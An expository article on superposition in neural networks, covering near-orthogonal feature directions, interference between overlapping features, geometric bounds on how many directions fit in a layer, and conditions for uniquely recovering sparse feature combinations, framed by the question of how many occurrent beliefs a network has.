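# Near-orthogonal features, interference and whether a neural network has a definite number of beliefs

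## Features, activations and occurrent beliefs

In superposition, a layer of an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. It can do this because the properties lie along directions that are almost perpendicular. Researchers proposed the idea to explain why single units in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. The overlap between directions makes it harder to tell which properties a network is representing at a given moment, and therefore which beliefs, if any, are active.

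Suppose a language model is processing a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher records the numbers inside one layer at that moment and uses them to compute how strongly the layer represents various properties. The Golden Gate Bridge scores 9, San Francisco 5 and suspension bridges 3. Alcatraz scores 0.4, the Eiffel Tower 0.2, and hundreds of further items score slightly above zero. These scores do not settle how many beliefs the network has active, because nothing in them marks 3 as high enough and 0.4 as too low. The items on the list are also not beliefs as they stand. "San Francisco" names a place, whereas a belief would be that San Francisco is foggy, or expensive, or in California.

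The scores are invented, but Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found the same pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, as they report in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues considered several explanations for the weak activations. The strength of an activation might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or the researchers' label for the feature might be slightly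 wrong. Other features that are not exactly perpendicular to this one might also be interfering with it. Which explanation is right matters for the question about beliefs, because a weak activation could express low confidence or could be a by-product of something else.

### Layers, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call each output position a neuron, and the value it takes for a given input its activation. A layer with d neurons therefore produces a list of d numbers, its activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but a language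 model computes a new activation vector at each layer for each piece of text it processes.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", whose value the network encodes. It is hard to say exactly which properties qualify, and this makes features hard to count. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding program might have discovered. They wrote the paper with the third definition in mind: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

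The working assumption in most of this research is that each feature has a feature direction, a vector along which the layer encodes it. Write w₁, …, wₘ for the directions of m features, each of length 1, and x₁, …, xₘ for the features' values on some input. The activation vector h is then approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

A feature with value zero contributes nothing, and a feature with a large value moves h far along its direction. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested this additivity by giving an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both together. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Over ten such examples, the match was better than a baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels, so the network introduces the additivity.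 Ten examples illustrate the assumption but are too few to show how widely it holds.

The readout of a feature is the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If all the feature directions are perpendicular to one another, each readout equals the feature's true value.

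If the feature directions are not orthogonal, some of each active feature leaks into the readouts of the others, which is called interference. For example, two features in two dimensions might have directions (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995), about 84 degrees apart, and values 9 and 0. The activation vector is then (9, 0), and the readout of the second feature is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, even though the property it represents is absent. In the opening case, an overlap of about 0.044 between the directions for Alcatraz and the bridge would by itself account for almost all of the 0.4 that Alcatraz scored.

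Interference would be overwhelming if all the features were active at once. It stays manageable because features are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them have the value zero on any one input. Elhage and colleagues observed that language models have information about people of modest public standing, including themselves. Text presumably mentions such a person far less than once in a million words, so a feature for that person is almost never active and almost never interferes with other features.

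### Superposition and mixed neurons

A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A layer that stores more features than that must let some directions overlap, and this is called superposition when the features remain recoverable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it by storing three primary colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, so any two directions have an inner product of −1/2. Pure red then gives a readout of 1 for red and −1/2 for green and for blue. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes both errors, so the two-dimensional space can store three features. In spaces of many dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than 1/2, and the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

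Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several different things. For example, a brain cell that neuroscientists had associated with pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in the same television series. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why such mixed responses do not imply that features overlap.

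Two neurons can represent two features with one neuron each, so that the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron is now polysemantic, because either feature changes both neurons when it is active. The inner product of the two directions is still 0 (−0.5 + 0.5), so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. The neurons are polysemantic here because of the choice of axes, whereas superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

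Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover all their values to within a stated tolerance. A decoder here is any procedure for recovering feature values from the activation vector. The definition also covers two overlapping features in a layer with a hundred spare dimensions. The case that matters for counting is when features outnumber dimensions, which makes overlap unavoidable.

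### Where the hypothesis came from

The superposition hypothesis in its current form dates from the 2022 work of Elhage and colleagues, who were trying to explain polysemantic neurons. A network would be easier to study if each neuron stood for one intelligible property. In some image-recognition networks a fair number do, but in language models such neurons seemed to be rare. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network with few neurons approximates a much larger and sparser network in which every feature would have its own neuron, and that this compression causes interference.

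"Toy Models of Superposition" supports the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, using small networks trained on artificial data whose features were known in advance. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense (active most of the time), the network learned perpendicular directions for the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

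Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the idea had predecessors. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) credits Arora and colleagues with first discussing it in modern deep learning, in 2018. They studied word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. The vector for "tie", for instance, was a mixture of several components, the most important of which lay close to words for clothing and words for competition records.

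An older version of superposition, which Klindt and colleagues trace to Paul Smolensky's 1990 work, is closer to the question of belief because it concerns propositions, which one can believe. On Smolensky's definition, a network uses superposition if its representation of "A and B" is the sum of its representation of A and its representation of B. The features in the 2022 version are mostly properties, so applying it to belief still requires a step from properties to propositions.

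In 2022, it was an open question how far the hypothesis described large trained networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Opinion has since moved towards the hypothesis, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write of "ample evidence" in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. But some of the cited evidence is weaker than it appears. Sparse autoencoders find many intelligible features in language models, but *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* cautions that it is unclear how much this success supports the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

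### Vehicles, contents and beliefs

Researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of its input, which philosophers distinguish. Iwan Williams documented both uses in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In one influential paper on image recognition, features are mostly parts of the network, such as edge detectors in its early layers. In the paper by Elhage and colleagues, they are mostly properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, though a curve detector is sometimes called a feature too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues recommend the philosophical terms "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In a layer,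 activity along a feature direction is a candidate vehicle, and "mentions a dog" is its content. The number of vehicles need not equal the number of contents.

Types also differ from tokens. The word "bridge" is one type, and a page on which it occurs four times contains four tokens of it. To token a representation is to produce an actual occurrence of it at some time, as opposed to merely being able to. Engineers use "tokens" in a different sense, for the pieces of text that a language model processes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who types 4 into a spreadsheet causes the computer to token a machine-language sentence meaning that cell A1 has the value 4. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a type, and a model tokens it each time the feature takes a nonzero value in an activation vector. A model processing a long passage about the bridge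 may token the feature hundreds of times.

In the standard philosophical sense, a belief is an attitude to a proposition, roughly that of taking it to be true. Beliefs can be standing or occurrent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks that plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought in mind. Most of the time, his belief is only a standing one. It becomes occurrent when he thinks about it and stops being occurrent when he turns to something else. Some philosophers doubt that the occurrent episode is itself a belief. If believing something means having a lasting pattern of dispositions, then a passing thought can only be a manifestation of the belief.

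Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the dispute by suggesting the word "judgement" for the occurrent state. On his account, a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and the counterpart in a network would be something that training has left in the weights. Actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia would correspond to a pattern of activation. Chalmers states this in passing and does not argue for it, but it fits how networks work, since the weights persist from one input to the next and activations do not. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, similarly distinguishes contents stored in weights from contents of activation vectors, and adds that in typical language models the distances between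 activation vectors can carry content as well as the directions within them. A list of active directions may therefore leave out some of what carries content.

Whether current networks have beliefs at all is disputed. Chalmers proposes speaking of "generalized propositional attitudes", a category broad enough to include a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees. The question of how many such states are active at once arises for this broad category as much as for beliefs in the strict sense.

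### Three counts

Someone who asks how much a layer represents may have any of three numbers in mind. The first is the number of features the layer could hold. This is a property of the layer, not of its activity at a given moment, and it depends on how much overlap and error one tolerates. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that enter into discussions of a layer's "capacity". Templeton and colleagues fitted three lists of features to the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. They chose these sizes, so the length of an autoencoder's list doesn't measure how many features the layer could hold.

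The number of features active now, written k, describes a single activation vector and is normally far smaller than the number of features stored. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. For example, 1,000 features with at most three active at a time allow about 167 million patterns. A layer can therefore be in a very large number of distinguishable states even though k is small in each. Finding k from readouts requires deciding how large a readout must be to count as activity, because a small readout may be only interference.

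Neither of the other two numbers determines how many beliefs are active now. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even the proposition doesn't determine the attitude, since a system can represent the same proposition as true, as a goal, or as a supposition for the sake of argument. A full record of a system's attitudes over time, which Chalmers calls thought logging, would have to capture both the proposition and the attitude.

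If we ignore the faint scores in the opening case, we can assume that exactly three features are active: the bridge, San Francisco and suspension bridges. The network might have one occurrent belief, that the bridge is in San Francisco, or two, if it also judges that the bridge is a suspension bridge. Or it might be representing the topic of the sentence without taking anything to be true, in which case k is three but the network has no occurrent beliefs.

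## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

The number of features a layer could hold depends partly on geometry. A short calculation with random vectors shows why the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, and how strongly it depends on the permitted overlap. The overlap μ of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. Most of the examples below use d = 4,096, the width of several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 2 7B.

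### Random directions

The simplest way to find many nearly perpendicular directions is to choose them at random. Each of the d entries of a vector can be set by a coin toss, to 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so this "sign vector" has length 1.

The inner product of two random sign vectors is a sum of d independent terms, each equally likely to be 1/d or −1/d, so its mean is 0. Each term has variance 1/d², and the terms are independent, so their variances add. The inner product therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and roughly three-quarters of random pairs are within one degree of perpendicular.

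Large overlaps are rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability that the inner product exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−μ²d/2). For μ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, this bound is less than 3 in a billion.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, go from this bound on one pair to a bound on a whole set. A set of m vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair exceeds μ is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs, which is less than m²exp(−μ²d/2). That quantity is at most 1 as long as

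m ≤ exp(μ²d/4)

so at least one choice of that many vectors keeps every overlap within μ. With a tenth as many vectors, a random choice succeeds at least 99% of the time. For d = 4,096, the formula gives these numbers:

| Permitted overlap μ | Smallest angle between directions | Directions certain to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° | about 13 |
| 0.10 | 84° | about 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 81° | about 10 billion |
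| 0.20 | 78° | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the permitted overlap μ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the count by about 20 trillion, because μ is squared in the formula's exponent. An estimate of how many directions fit in a layer is therefore useful only if it specifies the overlap. Doubling the width d at a fixed overlap has a smaller effect. It squares the count, so 8,192 dimensions have room for about 780 million directions at μ = 0.1.

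The same calculation applies to the low scores in the opening example, where the Golden Gate Bridge scored 9 and an overlap of about 0.044 was enough to give Alcatraz 0.4. In 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of 0.044 is 2.8 standard deviations from zero. If a million other features had random directions, more than 2,000 of them would score 0.4 or higher through interference from the bridge alone.

The table gives numbers of directions that are certain to fit, but the true maximum can be much larger. At μ = 0.05 the formula gives only 13 directions, although the 4,096 coordinate axes are all perpendicular. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, points out that a vector with equal entries has a small overlap with every axis, as does one whose entries alternate in sign. One can extend this idea by starting with the single entry 1 and repeatedly replacing each vector v with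 (v, v) and (v, −v). After twelve doublings this gives 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors with entries of 1 or −1. Scaled to unit length, each has an inner product of size 1/64 with every axis, so together with the axes they make 8,192 directions with overlaps of at most 1/64.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Papers on superposition often support the exponential count with the 1984 Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Elhage and colleagues cite it, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents the count as a consequence of it. The lemma itself is about compressing data. For any N points in a space of any dimension, and any distortion δ between 0 and 1, some linear map into d dimensions multiplies every squared distance between the points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, provided d is greater than 8 ln N/δ². The required d grows only with the logarithm of N. In Luisto's example,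 10,000 images of a million pixels each fit into about 7,000 dimensions at a distortion of 0.1, and 10 million images need only about 13,000.

Applying the lemma to the origin and m perpendicular unit vectors in m dimensions gives m nearly perpendicular directions. The map roughly preserves each vector's length, which is its distance from the origin, and the distance between any two vectors. Lengths and distances determine inner products, so the inner products stay within about 2δ of zero. Since d grows only with the logarithm of m, m can grow exponentially with d.

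The lemma gives poor estimates at the widths of smaller language models. By Luisto's rough calculation, it guarantees only about 13 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, when overlaps may reach about 1/3. The argument from random sign vectors guarantees about 1.8 billion in the same case. The lemma addresses a harder problem, preserving distances within any set of points, and using it to control inner products gives an exponent of roughly μ²d/32 instead of μ²d/4. It is therefore a good reason to expect the number of directions to grow exponentially with dimension, but a poor way to calculate how many fit in a particular layer.

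### Upper limits

The Welch bound, from 1974, is a minimum for the overlap of m unit vectors in d dimensions when m is larger than d:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Shi and colleagues outline a short proof that starts by arranging all the inner products in an m × m matrix. Each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries add up to m. This total equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along certain directions. The vectors lie in d dimensions, so at most d of the eigenvalues are nonzero. If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d.

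Because this matrix is symmetric, its squared eigenvalues have the same sum as its squared entries. The m diagonal entries are all 1, so the squares of the other m(m − 1) entries sum to at least m²/d − m. The average of these squares is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest is at least the average.

For three directions in two dimensions, the bound is 1/2, which is exactly the overlap of the three primary colours in their triangle. As m grows, the bound rises towards 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that limit is 1/64, and the bound for a million directions is already very close to it. Random directions also have a root-mean-square inner product of 1/√d, so carefully arranging a very large set can remove its worst overlaps but can hardly reduce the typical overlap below that of random directions.

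Solving the Welch bound for m gives a limit on the number of directions when μ is below 1/√d:

m ≤ d(1 − μ²) / (1 − dμ²)

*New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) derives the same limit from a theorem by Noga Alon. At μ = 0.01, the limit is about 6,900 directions in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than two per dimension. The number of directions can grow exponentially with d only if overlaps larger than 1/√d are allowed.

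For those larger overlaps, the Welch bound places no limit on m, but another of Alon's results does. Garg and colleagues state it for an m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal and every other entry smaller than μ in size, where μ is between 1/√m and 1/2. The rank of such a matrix, which is the number of dimensions its rows span, is at least a constant times ln m/(μ² ln(1/μ)). The matrix of inner products has rank at most d, so m can be no larger than exp(Cμ²d ln(1/μ)) for some constant C. This exponent differs from the μ²d/4 of random vectors only by a constant factor and the slowly changing factor ln(1/μ). The number of directions in the best possible arrangement therefore depends on width and overlap in nearly the same way as the number in a random one. Garg and colleagues note that Alon's result also shows that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is close to the best possible of its kind.

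The constant C is unspecified, so the theorem does not give a maximum for any particular layer. Finding the exact maximum is a variant of the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions. Luisto used a simpler method that gives each direction its own patch of a sphere's surface and divides the total area by the area of a patch. For 768 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1, this allows more than 10¹³⁴ directions. The method greatly overestimates the number, since at an overlap of zero it allows more than 10¹¹⁶ directions when only 768 fit. Luisto estimates that one can construct between 1,000 and 100,000 directions at an overlap of 0.1.

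### How features share the dimensions

The overlap of a set depends only on its worst pair. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the whole arrangement by assigning each feature a capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it receives. For directions of length 1, the capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the sum of the squared inner products between feature i's direction and all the others. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality.

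A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features that point in opposite directions have an inner product of −1, so each has a capacity of 1/2. In the triangle, each direction has an inner product of −1/2 with each of the other two. The squares of these inner products add up to 1/2, so each capacity is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In a regular pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 2/5, and the total is again 2.

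Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities add up to at most d. They treat row i of the matrix of inner products as a vector in m-dimensional space, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and the i-th coordinate axis. All the rows lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, so Cᵢ cannot exceed the squared length of the projection onto that subspace of the unit vector along the i-th axis. The squared lengths of all m projections add up to the subspace's dimension, which is at most d.

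If a layer with 4,096 dimensions stored a million features, their average capacity could be at most about 0.004. A feature with such a small capacity might still be easy to read when active, because its capacity depends on its overlaps with all the other features, nearly all of which are inactive on any one input.

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how a small model should divide its capacity among features. The model estimates a weighted sum of the squares of its features, where a larger weight makes a feature more important. In the best solution, the most important features each receive a full dimension, the least important receive nothing, and those in between may receive fractions. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, so it is high for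 sparse features. For example, a feature that is zero 95% of the time, and otherwise takes values spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 36. If all features are like this, those with between about 6% and 100% of the importance needed for a full dimension receive a fraction of one. These thresholds are for this model and may not apply to language models.

### Estimates for trained language models

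*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in actual language models. Its "representational capacity" is a number of directions for a whole model, whereas the capacities above are fractions for single features.

The estimates are based on measurements of token embeddings, the learned vectors that a model first converts tokens into. For each of 45 openly available models, Guha computed the cosine of the angle between every pair of embeddings and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the allowed overlap for that model. Guha chose this threshold to separate chance overlaps from the larger ones between related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats".

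The threshold was below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14. Those 14 are mostly small, and nearly all use the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them. Guha made no estimate for them because their embeddings tend to point in broadly similar directions. The gap between the two groups may reflect the choice of models. Applying Guha's rule to the averages that Luisto reports for some older models gives thresholds of 0.13 for RoBERTa-base, 0.16 for T5-base and 0.18 for T5-small, all of which lie in the gap.

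For the low class, Guha needed a formula to turn an overlap into a number of directions. A computer program started with between 2,000 and 32,000 random vectors, in spaces of 32 to 4,096 dimensions, and adjusted them to make their largest overlap as small as possible. The results closely followed

m = d × exp(μ²d/1.293)

with an average error of 8% in the predicted overlap. A version with four adjustable constants reduced the error to 5%, and Guha used it for the final estimates. Most of these lie between about 500,000 and 100 billion directions. Llama 2 7B, with a threshold of 0.0645, has room for about 40 million. Llama 2 70B is an outlier at 8 × 10¹⁵, because its threshold is almost 0.1.

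The formula is weak evidence for these figures. The program never arranged more than 32,000 vectors, so the estimate for Llama 2 7B extrapolates more than a thousandfold beyond the data. The two versions of the formula fit the data almost equally well, but the simpler one gives about 2.2 billion directions for this model, over 50 times as many as the other. Guha describes the estimates as upper bounds, but the formula is based on the results of one method of arranging vectors, and a better method might pack in more.

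The formula also uses the largest overlap in a set, whereas Guha measured a threshold that many pairs of embeddings exceed. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about 2% of pairs lie above it. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens, which form about 512 million pairs, so about 10 million pairs would overlap by more than the supposed maximum.

This mismatch undermines one of Guha's main conclusions. With the measured threshold, a formula fitted to random vectors allows only 277 directions for Llama 2 7B, far fewer than its 32,000 embeddings. Guha infers that training has packed the embeddings much more efficiently than chance would. But 32,000 random vectors would also exceed the formula's limit. The mean plus two standard deviations of their overlaps would be about 0.031, and at that threshold the formula allows only three or four directions.

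A correct count for embeddings might not apply to features. Embeddings are fixed vectors at the model's input, while features may be directions in any layer, and Guha presents the step from embeddings to features as a hypothesis. Guha also warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. For a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the estimate from 240 million directions to 200 trillion. Small differences in the threshold, which Guha chose by rule of thumb, can therefore also account for much of the difference between models.

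### Available directions and actual features

The number of nearly orthogonal directions is a property of the space, so an untrained layer with random weights has as many available as a trained layer of the same width. Finding out which directions a particular network uses requires evidence about that network. A trained network might use only a small fraction of the available directions, since it also has to learn each feature from data and make use of it.

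The number of nearly perpendicular directions is not a strict limit on the number of features either. Garg and colleagues show that a layer can store features along directions that are almost parallel. They start with nearly perpendicular directions and add the same long vector to each, which makes them all point roughly the same way. One can still recover each feature's value by taking the inner product of the layer's activations with a probe, a separate vector that is nearly perpendicular to the added one. Each feature's direction needs to be nearly perpendicular to the probes for other features. The feature directions need to be nearly perpendicular to one another only if each serves as its own probe.

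Features can also be unreadable even when their overlaps are small, because interference from several active features can add up. The total depends on k, the number of features active at once, which does not appear in any of the formulas for counting directions.

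## How overlapping features interfere and when they can be told apart

Someone who knows the feature directions can often calculate the interference in a layer's readouts and remove it, which leaves a definite number of active features. But sometimes two different combinations of features produce the same activation vector, and then no one can tell from the vector alone which combination is present.

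### Signal and interference

The readout of feature i from an activation vector h has two parts:

rᵢ = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, summing over every feature j other than i

Here ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the inner product of two feature directions. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Only active features contribute, so the sum has at most k nonzero terms. If no value is larger than 1 in size, the interference is at most kμ. Garg and colleagues call interference positive when it raises a readout and negative when it lowers one. Shi and colleagues add a third term for the effect of the residual, which is any part of the activation vector that no listed feature explains.

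The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks shows both kinds of interference. Its five directions lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have one of −0.81. If the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1, then, as Levine notes, feature 1 reads 1.31 instead of 1, and so does feature 2. Features 3 and 5 each have one active neighbour and one active non-neighbour, so they read 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.5. Feature 4 is not next to either active feature, so it reads −1.62. If features never take negative values, the negative readings correctly identify the three inactive features.

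A different pair gives a misleading result. When features 1 and 3 are active at strength 1, each has a readout of only 0.19 because they interfere negatively with each other. Feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive but has the highest readout, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

### A hundred active features among a million

Interference is weaker in a space of many dimensions, but it can affect far more features. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million features, each in an independent, uniformly random direction. Exactly 100 features are active, all at strength 1.

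The readout of an inactive feature is then the sum of 100 inner products, each with mean 0 and variance 1/4,096. The sum has variance 100/4,096, so its standard deviation is 10/64, or about 0.156. The readout of an active feature has almost the same spread around 1. If both kinds of readout follow a normal distribution, counting every feature above some threshold gives these results on average:

| Threshold | Active features counted | Inactive features counted | Total |
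|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | about 27,400 | about 27,500 |
| 0.5 | 100 | about 690 | about 790 |
| 0.7 | 97 | 4 | 101 |
| 0.8 | 90 | fewer than 1 | 90 |

A threshold of 0.3 is nearly twice the standard deviation of the interference, but with a million candidates even a small error rate produces many errors. The threshold of 0.7 gives almost the right total only because the four inactive features it includes roughly offset the three active ones it misses. Choosing 0.7 also requires knowing in advance how strong the active features are and roughly how many there are.

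The normal distribution is a good approximation for sums of this many small terms. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) used it to predict how often readouts would be wrong in simulated layers with up to 4,096 features, and the predictions were close when errors were rare. The other assumptions are less realistic. Training does not choose directions at random, and active features differ in strength. An active feature with a strength of 0.3 would be hard to find in this layer because more than 27,000 inactive features would have readouts at least that high.

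### Removing interference

The layer in this example still contains enough information to find the 100 active features. One can subtract from h the directions of the 90 or so features with readings above 0.8. This leaves the sum of only ten feature directions, so the standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.156 to about 0.05. The ten missing features now have readings close to 1, and every inactive feature almost certainly has a reading below 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out exactly the missing ten. About one time in seven, an inactive feature also passes the first threshold, but the mistake can be detected because the feature's reading after the subtraction is about −1.

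This decoder is nonlinear, because the readouts determine what it subtracts. The ReLU, a common and much simpler nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the example of the primary colours. Shi and colleagues show its effect with two features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. The activation is h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Applying the ReLU to h gives an estimate of x₁, and applying it to −h gives an estimate of x₂. Both estimates are correct unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and both estimates are 0.

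If p is 0.01, both features are active on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder can't account for more than half, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature.

With more features, linear decoders can do far worse. Shi and colleagues prove a bound implying that, when features are uncorrelated and vary equally, a linear decoder can account for at most d/m of their total variance, or about 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Yet thresholding the plain readouts at 0.7 still identified 97 of the 100 active features, with four false alarms. So a poor score for a linear decoder is weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

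### Collisions

A collision occurs when two different combinations of active features produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. This happens with the three primary colours in the earlier example. Their directions are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so the activation vector is the same when red, green and blue are all active at equal strength as when none is active. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves the vector unchanged.

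This collision disappears if at most two colours can be active and none can be negative. Subtracting the lowest readout from all three and dividing the results by 1.5 then recovers the values exactly. For example, if red and green are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the procedure returns 1, 1 and 0. But if negative values are possible, blue at strength −1 gives the same readouts, so the vector could represent either one active feature or two. Whether a vector is ambiguous therefore depends on which combinations of values can occur.

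The pentagon has a collision even if all values lie between 0 and 1. Features 1 and 3, each at strength 1, add up to a vector of length about 0.62 in direction 2. Feature 2 alone, at that strength, produces the same vector. The vector therefore doesn't determine whether one feature is active or two.

The second collision is possible only because features can be partially active. One feature at partial strength can produce the same vector as two at full strength. If each of the five features had to be either 0 or 1, the 32 possible combinations would produce 31 different vectors, and the only collision would be between having all five features active and having none active.

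If features can take any combination of values, collisions are unavoidable in superposition. Finding the values of m features from d numbers means solving d equations with m unknowns. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that such a system has infinitely many solutions when m is larger than d, provided that the directions span the space. They therefore ask when there is only one sparse solution, meaning one with few nonzero values.

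### When a sparse combination is unique

Whether overlapping features can be told apart depends on the smallest number of feature directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals zero. Bruckstein and colleagues call this number the spark. If k features produce an activation vector and k is less than half the spark, every other combination that produces the same vector uses more than k features.

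To prove this, suppose that two different combinations produce the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of directions that equals zero, so these directions are linearly dependent and there are at least as many of them as the spark. Each feature in the difference is active in at least one of the two combinations. The combinations therefore have at least as many active features between them as the spark, so they cannot both have fewer than half that number.

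Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the pentagon has a spark of 3. The theorem therefore guarantees only that no other single feature produces the same vector as feature 2, but features 1 and 3 together do produce it. So the sparsest explanation of a vector may be unique and still not be the true one. Ruling out the alternatives requires an independent reason to think that few features are active.

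Computing the spark of a long list of directions can be impractical, because it may require checking an enormous number of subsets. The overlap μ is much easier to compute and gives a lower limit. *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) credits Donoho and Elad with the proof that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. To see why, take s directions whose weighted sum is zero and pick the one with the largest weight. The inner product of the whole sum with this direction must also be zero, so the other s − 1 terms have to cancel the largest weight. Each of those terms is at most μ times that weight, so (s − 1)μ must be at least 1. A combination of k features is therefore the only one with k or fewer features if

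k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

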